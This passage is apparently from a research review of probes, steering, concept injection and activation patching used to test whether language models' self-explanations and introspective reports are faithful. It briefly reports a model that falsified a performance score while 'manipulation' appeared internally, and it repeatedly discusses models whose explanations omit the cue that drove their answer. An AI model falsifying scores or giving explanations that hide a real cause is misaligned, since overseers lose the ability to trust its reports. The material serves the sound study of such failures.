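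selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that a probe depends on what the model represents. In one study, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same label in the control task. The control therefore tests memorisation of a list and doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, though another test had ranked it the most selective. The researchers questioned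 the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. If a model's activations identify each word, they already supply much of what a probe needs to look up the word's label.

Memorisation is probably a minor concern in Martorell and Bianchi's study, since a difference between two averages can't store many individual labels. That difference could still capture any feature that the two instructions reliably change, including tone. A better control would keep the tone the same while changing the state.

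### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Even if a probe avoids all these problems and detects the colleague's recommendation in the model's internal computation, the recommendation may have had no effect on the answer.

In the earlier two-entry example, the first entry of the activation carried the colleague's opinion. If the model's choice between Saturn and Jupiter depends only on the second entry, a probe will always read the opinion correctly, but changing the first entry won't change the answer. *Learning to Read Out* describes something similar in Pythia-6.9B, whose activations distinguished singular from plural subjects early in training, before its output step used that difference.

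Older research on probes had already raised the concern that a model may encode a property without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained some models on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, even when the models had learned their word representations from scratch, so a model can evidently encode a property that its task never required.

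Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), tested more directly whether a model uses the properties that probes find. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the representations of BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They then fed what remained to the word-prediction layer to see whether its predictions changed. A property that probes could read accurately did not necessarily affect the predictions. The method applies the logic of a behavioural test inside the model, and it works only if it removes the whole property and little else.

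Many later studies add a direction instead of removing one. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining a probe with steering is a stronger test than either alone, because a readable direction may be a by-product with no influence on the output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example. A probe distinguished true statements from false ones with perfect accuracy, but on one set of trials, a model trained with rewards never gave the truthful answer, however strongly the researchers steered it along the probe's direction. They could put the effect below 0.3 percentage points for each condition they tested, because there were no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. Steering might still have made the truthful answer slightly more probable without leading the model to give it.

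*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found a similar gap in chains of thought. A probe that seems to read a model's final answer halfway through its reasoning may instead be reading the option the model is about to mention. When the researchers swapped the part of the activations that their probe read, the next option mentioned often changed, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% without the swap. They call this result exploratory and do not claim that the final answer is insensitive to the swap, because they did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as none.

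Other evidence makes the contrast between encoding and use less stark. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model is under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a long list, here of 16,384. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False":

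| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features that ranked high for both alignment with the probe and estimated effect on the answer | 12.1% |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, although the paper's title suggests that the model did not use what the probe read. The attempt to find the influential features from the probe's weights alone failed. The features most aligned with the probe affected its reading more than those in the third row did, but changed only half as many answers. A researcher who inspects a probe's weights to see what the model relied on could easily choose the wrong features.

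When a probe succeeds where the model errs, it is also risky to infer that the model ignored the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, point out that the output may still contain it. For example, if a model gave the right answer the second-highest probability whenever it answered wrongly, a probe could find the right answer in the activations, but anyone could also find it in the full list of output probabilities. In their data, probes trained on the final activations had no detectable advantage on such errors over probes trained on the output scores. Steering with a probe also repaired some of the errors.

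Information can also affect the output without a probe being able to find it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations for an object altered the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count well from the activations for the same parts of the image, but changing those activations no longer had any effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering with a lens that applies a language model's own output step to its earlier layers. Of 72 comparisons, only steering worked in ten and only the lens worked in three. The colleague's recommendation may therefore have influenced the output even if a probe finds no trace of it.

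### Representations a model can put into words

Since models encode more than they use, they may also encode more than they can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find the part that is available for reports, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, either immediately or later on. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final layer at that position and later ones, written *t*′. It then averages over positions and 1,000 texts:

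*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Averaging over many texts separates the model's general readiness to say a word from the word's role in one context. The model's usual output step then turns *J*ₗ*h* into a list of words. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these word directions can combine to form. It accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

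In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model said it had thought of rugby. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, which makes this result less surprising.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the J-space has a special role in reports. The researchers found a direction for each concept without using the lens, by comparing the model's activations when they asked about that concept with its activations when they asked about 100 others. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The part inside typically held only 6–7% of the direction's variance. Using it for the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers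 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to zero when they prevented it from altering the J-space.

This suggests that a probe and a model's report can sometimes disagree even when the model isn't hiding anything. A probe trained on the full activations may draw mainly on information outside the J-space, which the model can hardly report. But models can also leave out information they could report. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a model that falsified a performance score while "manipulation" appeared in its J-space.

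The findings also give some reason to trust reports about what a model has in mind, because changing the J-space changes the report. But asking the question may put something in the J-space that wasn't there before. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense. When they asked it to predict the next word, it kept to the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model read the same passage. A correct answer about when the events took place therefore doesn't show that the model could have reported the tense while it was only using it to predict the next word.

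The J-space may also have little to do with the behaviour that needs explaining. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. After this edit, a report can accurately reflect the J-space and still be wrong about the language the model would write in. Claude's false account of addition might have a similar cause, if the two paths that produced the sum were among the processes it could not report.

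## What activation interventions show about self-explanations

When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space, the model named the wrong language but kept writing in the right one. Interventions can therefore test two things. To test whether a model's report depends on an internal state, researchers can change that state and see whether the report changes accordingly. They can also test whether a self-explanation is right about what caused an answer, by changing the cause it names and seeing whether the answer changes. In the planet case, the first test would add a representation of the colleague's recommendation to the activations and ask the model what had influenced it. The second would remove the representation of Saturn's fast rotation and check whether the model still answered (B).

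### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran experiments of the first kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which he first published in 2025. His method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread", record its activations just before it replies, and subtract the average activations for many other words. The result is a vector for the concept of bread.
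2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add the bread vector, multiplied by some strength, to the residual stream at one layer.
4. Have another language model judge the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, identifies the concept, and makes the claim before mentioning bread.

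The order in step 4 matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept, and a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could work out from its own words that something was wrong.

With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials, though this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model usually didn't report weak injections. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could make it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

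Lindsey has four criteria for an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report would have been different if the state had been different.
- Internality: the state influences the report inside the model, and not through words the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the report comes from a representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about bread", and not from a mere urge to say "bread".

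Concept injection tests the first two directly, and the rule about order addresses the third. The evidence for the fourth is indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges. An urge to say "bread" doesn't explain why a model would first answer yes when asked about injected thoughts, so the model presumably represents the fact that something is unusual.

### Whether injection merely makes the model say yes

But an injection might make a model answer yes without the model detecting anything. Models normally answer no to this question, and any disturbance might make them less likely to answer no to questions in general.

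To test whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also considered whether the model might claim to detect a concept just so it could talk about it, so he tried a prompt that invited it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

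The control with unrelated questions can miss a general push towards "yes", because it counts answers without measuring how close the model was to giving the other answer. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" determines their relative probabilities. Suppose "no" leads by 4 on the question about injected thoughts and by 10 on a question about breathing underwater. If an injection moves both differences 5 points towards "yes", the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 73% on the first question, but only from 0.005% to 0.7% on the second. Counting answers would then show an effect only on the first question.

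In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared logits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. Injections shifted the logits for the detection question and the factual questions by almost exactly the same amount. At the first layer and highest strength, the shifts were 3.19 and 3.22. Across all the combinations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. For this model, a general push towards "yes" completely explains the apparent detections.

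This result is hard to generalise to larger models. Without an injection, "no" led by 3.96 in the small Llama model, so even a shift of 3.19 would usually have left it answering "no". Opus 4.1, by contrast, said "yes" and often named the concept. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that introspection might emerge only in larger models.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 20 control questions, most of which each model answered with no without injection. Among those, injection noticeably raised the rate of yes answers on only one question per model, which for Qwen was whether it had a special interest in fruits. The researchers also estimated the model's preference between yes and no at intermediate layers, and found that injections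 during control questions generally favoured no. The general bias that explains the small model's behaviour therefore does not explain these results well.

A narrower bias remains possible. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording about experimental trials but changed what the experimenter was said to be doing. In 29% of coherent replies at one setting, the Qwen model with an injection said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. Detection rates for real injections were higher, between 30% and 60%. If the same bias affects the original question, it could account for a substantial part of those detections, but not all.

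### Finding the disturbed sentence

A bias towards answering "yes" cannot help a model choose between numbered sentences. Hahami and colleagues showed their small Llama model ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They repeated this with the injection in each position, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the average. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it identified the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

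Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected at later layers. They explain that a later injection leaves the model fewer layers in which to process the disturbance. In a version with five sentences, they injected at layer 2 and examined the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. At layer 3, every head's attention increased most towards the disturbed sentence, but the correct number emerged gradually. The researchers could read it from the model's partial computation in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

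These results show that the answer depends on the disturbance, but they are weaker evidence that the model recognises it as an injected thought. The prompt already included the claim that a thought had been injected, and the model only had to complete the statement with a number. Asking which sentence was most important would be a helpful control, because the model might name the same sentence if attention flows to whatever is unusual. Injections at the earliest layers are also hard to distinguish from a change to the words, since the model has barely begun to process the text.

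### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Qwen's best detection rate at any layer was 53.9%, but its best rate of correctly identifying the concept was 13.9%. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 replies in which Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept. In 74.8% of them, it said "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect something unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then guess. Continued steering sometimes makes the guess correct.

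The wrong guesses alone are weaker evidence than they seem. The judge was told to be "extremely lenient", so it may have counted some near misses, such as "loaf" for "bread", as correct. Leaving those out would make the models' errors look less related to the injected concept than they really were.

Their other experiments don't have this problem. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, it claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less after injections in the second half of the network. In another experiment, putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as though Qwen had said it, improved identification much more than detection. The timing of Qwen's guesses was consistent with these results. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, while correct ones appeared about 15 to 43 words in, depending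 on the layer.

A model could detect a disturbance directly, because the altered state itself leads to the report, or it could infer one, for example because the altered activations make an ordinary conversation look odd. To separate these possibilities, Lederman and Mahowald disturbed a model while it read a transcript of the experiment and asked whether another model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence about whether it had. If the disturbed model relied on how odd the text seemed, it should make the same claim about the other model as about itself.

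At many layers, the models said yes about the other model as often as about themselves. At some early layers, they said yes much more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald took as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of the paper. But the prompt about the other model was also longer. When they asked Qwen about itself with a similarly long prompt, its detection rate fell to about the rate for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, yes answers became substantially more common, though often still less common than for Qwen itself. Lederman and Mahowald now say they are less confident in direct access. The remaining difference gives it some support, but only weak support, because the result changes so much with the prompt.

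The content of the injected vector matters more in an experiment by Lindsey that comes closer to asking for an explanation. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word. Claude normally said it was an accident, but more often said it was intentional if he had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the original sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the "bread" vector after the inserted reply, did not have as strong an effect. Claude therefore seems to judge whether it meant to say the word by comparing it with its earlier activations.

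The model then sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Its claim of intention depended on an internal state, but the reason it gave was false. A self-explanation can therefore be partly grounded, so evidence for one sentence of it may not support the next.

### How a detection happens inside a model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) mostly analysed Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and traced the effect through later layers. They used transcoders, which approximate part of a layer's computation with features that researchers can inspect and alter one at a time.

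Researchers found some features, which they call gates, that favour the answer "no". The gates are active when no vector has been injected and become less active when researchers inject a strong one. Many other features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates and become more active as an injection gets stronger. Each carrier responds to certain kinds of injection. Carriers related to geology might respond to "granite", for example, while others respond to surprised interjections. Together, the carriers allow many different injections to turn off the same default "no".

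When Macar and colleagues restored the top-ranked gates to their undisturbed values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' disturbed values into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The second result shows that the gates help cause the report, and that the report can be false when something other than an injection changes them.

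The researchers argue that this is not a simple bias towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction that promoted "yes", moving the activations one way along a line would encourage detection and moving them the other way would discourage it. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led to detection. This rules out the simplest kind of bias, but it's still possible that any disturbance makes the model generally less confident in "no". Checking whether the gates stay on when the model answers an unrelated question during an injection would help distinguish that possibility from introspection. Control questions like Lindsey's provide only indirect evidence on this.

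The ability also depends on training. The base version of Gemma, which had no training as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not distinguish the two. Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage at which this changes in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good replies, did not produce the ability, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies, did.

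| Training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, as released | −11.5 points |
| DPO after fine-tuning, as released | +9.8 points |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preference data | +0.6 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

DPO may have taught the model to reliably answer "no" by default, and an injection could then interrupt that default. The most closely studied gate fits this account, since its characteristic response is much weaker in the base version of Gemma. The base model may still contain information about the injection that this question doesn't bring out.

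In the assistant version of Gemma, Macar and colleagues found no false positives with the main prompt and several variations. False positives did appear when the prompt described injections as strong associations or asked the model to write a scene about an AI reporting its state. The model could also detect more injections than it did by default. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false positives. When the model denies detecting an injection, its trained style of answering may be the reason, since a detection can be visible inside the model despite the denial.

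### Comparing what an answer and its explanation depend on

Researchers can also start from the cause that an explanation names. If Claude says it chose Saturn because the planet rotates quickly, they can alter the model's representation of that rotation and see whether the answer changes. This requires knowing where the model represents the stated cause. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) avoids that requirement by using activation patching to find which internal activations the answer depends on and which the explanation depends on, then comparing the two.

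In the planet case, their method would work as follows. In the clean run, the hint recommends (B), and the model gives (B) a probability of, say, 0.8. In the corrupted run, the hint recommends (C), and the probability of (B) falls to 0.2. The researchers then repeat the corrupted run, but copy in the clean run's activation for one token at one layer. If the probability of (B) rises to 0.5, that activation has an effect of

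*p*(patched) − *p*(corrupted) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

Repeating this for each token after the change and for each layer produces a table of effects, *C*ₐ. The researchers then make a second table, *C*ₑ, for the probability of the words in the explanation, averaged over those words. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CaF = cos(*C*ₐ, *C*ₑ)

The score is 1 if the two sets of effects have the same pattern, even if one set is larger. Suppose we measure two activations, one for the hint and one for the question. If their effects on the answer are 0.6 and 0.1, and their effects on the explanation are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is about 0.35. The answer then depends mainly on the hint and the explanation mainly on the question, as we would expect for the Saturn reply.

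Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, the chat versions scored higher than the base versions, which had no assistant training. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.34 to 0.37 for the largest. The researchers infer that assistant training makes explanations more faithful. But they gave the base versions three worked examples and the chat versions none, so the prompt may account for some of the difference.

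They also compared their score with the one from Parcalabescu and Frank's method, which compares the contributions of input words without looking inside the model. On the same questions, that method scored the 9-billion-parameter chat model at 0.89 and the 27-billion-parameter one at 0.15, although the two models' Causal Faithfulness scores were almost equal. At least one of the methods must be measuring something besides faithfulness.

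A high score shows that the answer and the explanation depend on similar places in the model, but not that the explanation correctly describes what happened there. If the word "Saturn" in the hint influenced both, the tables could match even though the explanation mentioned only rotation. A faithful explanation could also score badly, because many of its words depend on grammar and on what the model has just written. The method is therefore better suited to finding suspicious cases than to confirming that an explanation is faithful. In the planet case, a researcher could follow up a low score by checking whether the hint had a large effect on the answer but little on the explanation.

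### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention may put a model in a state that it would never reach by itself. Yeo and colleagues show this with a task in which a Gemma model had to identify an illogical statement. The model correctly switched its preference when they replaced words to make the other answer correct, but it gave the two answers similar probabilities when they corrupted the input by adding random noise to the activations. Patching in a clean activation might then improve the answer simply by removing some of the noise, and a researcher could mistake this recovery for evidence that the activation carried the reason for the answer.

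Strong injections cause a related problem because they make many replies incoherent. Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent replies from their detection rates, and they kept some settings where this could have removed up to 95% of replies. The exclusion is reasonable because nonsense isn't a report, but the remaining replies may be unusual, so a high detection rate at such a setting may not reflect the injection's normal effect.

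Even an intervention with the expected effect can create a pathway that the model was not using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction within an activation. The earlier two-entry example can illustrate it. Again, the first entry records the colleague's opinion but only the second affects the answer. This time, the second is also the same with or without the hint:

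- with the hint, the activation is (3, 4);
- without the hint, it is (0, 4).

Patching the first entry from the run with the hint into the run without it does nothing to the answer. Patching the second does nothing either, because both values are 4. Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The activation with the hint lies 7/√2 along this direction, and the one without it lies 4/√2 along it. Adding the difference gives

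(0, 4) + (3/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1.5, 5.5)

The second entry has risen from 4 to 5.5. If values above 5 make the model choose Saturn, the patch changes the answer just as the hint would. But the hint never changed the second entry. The patch altered this entry, which influences the answer, by using a difference in an entry that does not. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry a dormant pathway.

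Makelov and colleagues found this in a real task, where a model must work out which person in a sentence receives something, and in the recall of facts. Methods that search automatically for a direction with the desired effect are especially likely to find such combinations. Patching can still identify a direction that carries the relevant information. They found one in the first task and confirmed it with other evidence about the mechanism. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than directions within a layer's intermediate computation.

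The two parts could both be in use, with effects that normally cancel out, and the patch would then expose a real mechanism by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics permits this interpretation, but find it implausible because, by their analysis, such directions should exist in every suitable layer between two model components that exchange the information. The dispute matters much more for the claim that a direction *did* carry the hint's influence than for the claim that it *can* change the answer.

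Concept injection can mislead in a similar way. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call it causal bypassing when an intervention causes an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. Injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model may name the right concept without recognising a thought about it. Macar and colleagues note that detecting that an injection occurred is a better test, because the concept of bread isn't directly connected to the concept of having received an injection.

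The results also depend on where and how strongly researchers intervene. The small Llama model could locate only early injections, while Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected at about two-thirds of its depth. Opus's judgement of whether it had meant to say an inserted word was most sensitive to injections slightly past the middle. Lindsey's 20% figure is for the best setting he found. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report a state. When researchers try many settings, a success at one is more convincing if they choose that setting using some concepts and test it on others.

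### From a disturbed model to an ordinary explanation

If a model passes a well-controlled injection test, this shows that a disturbance inside the model can, in some conditions, cause an accurate report through internal computation. It also shows that models can do more than repeat what they learned in training when they report on themselves, since no training text could reveal which trials contain an injection.

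An ordinary explanation need not rely on the same mechanism. The injection experiments mainly test whether a model detects something that doesn't belong in the conversation. In the planet case, the colleague's recommendation is in the prompt, so the model should represent it. A mechanism that detects anomalies would not flag it, even if the recommendation determined the answer. The results also depend on what the model is asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies to injections suggested introspection.

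Even if the ability did carry over, a model's failure to mention an influence would be only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Gemma detected about 39% of injections at the main setting and made no false claims. If it noticed ordinary influences equally well, it would miss 61% of those that were present and never report one that was absent, so the likelihood ratio for silence would be 0.61. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the hint had influenced the answer should lower that only to 38% when the model doesn't mention it. A positive report would be much stronger evidence if false claims were just as rare in ordinary conversation.

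An intervention on the answer supports a more direct conclusion, especially if it uses activations that the model produces naturally. A researcher could run the planet question with the original hint and replace the hint's activations with those from the sentence about the colleague's poster of Saturn. If the model then repeatedly answers Jupiter, but replacing them with activations from another recommendation of Saturn does not change the original answer, the recommendation probably helped to produce that answer. The explanation about rotation would have left out an important cause. To find out whether rotation was also a cause, the researcher would have to intervene on it separately.

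## Whether the three methods test the same claim

In the planet case, replacing the hint's activations tests whether the hint helped to produce the answer. A probe for the colleague's recommendation tests only whether the model represents the recommendation, which it could do without using it. Positive results from both methods therefore don't necessarily support the same claim.

For Kuorikoski and Marchionni, triangulation in the strict sense requires methods that measure or detect the same property. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, similarly require that all approaches used to study the causes of disease address the same underlying causal question. They add that researchers must consider the timing and duration of people's exposure to the suspected cause when comparing results. For example, a drug trial might lower people's blood pressure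 for five years, while a genetic variant lowers it for life. The drug and the variant could have different effects on heart disease even if neither study is biased.

A probe might find the colleague's recommendation in the activations when the model answers, or when it explains the answer. Only the second finding is evidence about what information the model had available when explaining.

### Encoded, perturbable and used

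Each method answers its own question about the planet case, and a positive result leaves a different gap:

| Method | Question | Why a positive result does not show that the explanation uses the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the hint | Does the hint affect the answer? | The model may explain the answer without returning to the hint |
| Probe | Do the activations encode the recommendation? | The model may encode it without using it |
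| Activation intervention | Does changing these activations alter the output? | The change may disrupt the output for an unrelated reason |

Eftekharizadeh separates three properties that people often conflate when they say that a model "knows why it answered". The recommendation is encoded if someone can read it from the activations. A site in the model is perturbable if changing its activations alters the output. The explanation uses the recommendation only if its content depends on *which* recommendation the activations carry. Almost any site a model needs to write fluent text is perturbable, so seeing the explanation change after altering one is little evidence that the explanation uses the recommendation.

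Earlier experiments showed that models can encode information without using it. Even when a concept can be both read and changed, the best direction for reading it may not be the best for changing it. Suppose the average activations for texts with and without some concept differ by (2, 2), and that within each group the first entry has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A probe that separates the groups well should rely mainly on the second entry, because it varies less. The standard formula divides each difference by its variance, giving (2/9, 2), which weights the second entry nine times as heavily as the first. But if the model responds equally to both entries, steering along this direction makes little use of the first.

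Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three models, adjusting each intervention to disturb unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference between averages than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best truthfulness probes were highly accurate, but steering along their directions had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the simple difference. For sentiment, steering along the best probe's direction worked about as well as steering along the simple difference, although directions between the two worked better. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe separated two kinds of heading perfectly, but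 steering along its direction had a much weaker effect than steering along the simple difference.

More accurate probes may be more likely to find something the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) reports the effects of removing directions in three models that predicted whether the model would change its answer. Removing the directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on the behaviour, although the 0.632 direction predicted it significantly better than chance. Removing the direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but the 0.632 result shows that statistically significant prediction is not enough to establish that a model uses a direction.

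### Links in a chain

These distinctions affect how much the methods support one another. The calculation in which three positive results raised a claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.96 assumed that all three tested whether the hint produced the answer. A probe is a poor test of that claim, because the model will probably encode the hint either way. Suppose the probe gives a positive result with probability 0.95 if the hint produced the answer and 0.90 if it did not. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and adding a positive probe result to positive results from two good tests raises the probability only from 0.87 to 0.88.

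A claim about the explanation requires more to be true. The explanation reuses the hint that produced the answer only if three links hold: the hint affected the answer, the model encodes the hint when it explains, and the explanation depends on that encoding. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests each link with a method that gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the link holds and 0.2 if it doesn't. For simplicity, the links are independent of one another.

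| Link | Probability before testing | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The hint affected the answer | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The model encodes the hint when it explains | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| The explanation depends on that encoding | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Each result has a likelihood ratio of 4 for its own link. If the researcher treated all three as evidence for the whole claim and multiplied the ratios, they would calculate that its probability rises from 0.14 to 0.91, instead of the correct 0.49.

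For the whole claim, the individual results have likelihood ratios of about 1.8, 1.1 and 2.5. Their product is 4.9, but the joint ratio is 6.2. The two differ because the results are not conditionally independent given that the whole claim is false, which it is if any link is missing.

The error is worse if the researcher has tested only the first two links. The correct probability is then 0.23, but multiplying the ratios gives 0.71. Adding more behavioural tests and probes cannot raise the probability above 0.30 unless the researcher also tests whether the explanation depends on the encoding.

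Evidence about different links is complementary. It shows which part of the claim needs more work, and strong evidence against one link counts against the whole claim. But evidence about one link doesn't corroborate the others. To corroborate the last link, a researcher needs another method that tests the same dependence. For example, they could keep the model's answer at (B), change the hint to recommend (D), and see whether the explanation changes. They could then alter the relevant activations directly and look for the same change.

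### An experiment on whether explanations reuse a cue

Eftekharizadeh's study is built around this comparison. It used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and a cue stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In terms of the planet question, the procedure was:

1. Ask the question with and without the cue to measure how much more often the model chooses (B) when the expert recommends it.
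2. Write (B) into the transcript as the model's answer and add "Why did you choose (B)? Because".
3. Do the same with a cue that names another wrong option, such as (D), while keeping the answer at (B).
4. Compare what the model computes and predicts in the two cases.

Keeping the answer fixed ensures that the explanation doesn't change just because the answer did. Both cues name wrong options, so the comparison also doesn't depend on whether the expert is right.

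| Model | Increase in choosing the cued option | Explanations that attributed the answer to the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Without the cue, the first three models chose the named option about 22% of the time. The cue raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points, which is strong evidence for the first link.

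The mention rates are also fairly accurate as counts. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a phrase search had flagged, then screened the rest of the 8,464 explanations and found eight mentions that the search had missed. Seven were missed because the explanation reached its 48-token limit just before naming the expert. But the short limit and the word "Because" may have encouraged models to give a single reason about the question itself, so the same models might mention the cue more often in longer explanations.

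The rates also include cases where the model had resisted the cue and then had to defend an answer it would not have given. Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 16.7% of these cases, but in only 3.1% of those where it had followed the cue. Its overall rate therefore overstates how often it acknowledged an influence on its own choice.

To detect effects too small to change the text, Eftekharizadeh measured the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token just before it began its explanation. The scale expresses an intervention's effect as a fraction of the effect of changing the cue from (B) to (D). Suppose there are only two possible first words, and changing the cue raises the probability of one from 40% to 60%. An intervention that raises it to 45% scores 0.25. The full formula is

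Δ = ⟨*p*\* − *p*, *u*⟩ / ⟨*p*′ − *p*, *u*⟩, where *u* = log *p*′ − log *p*

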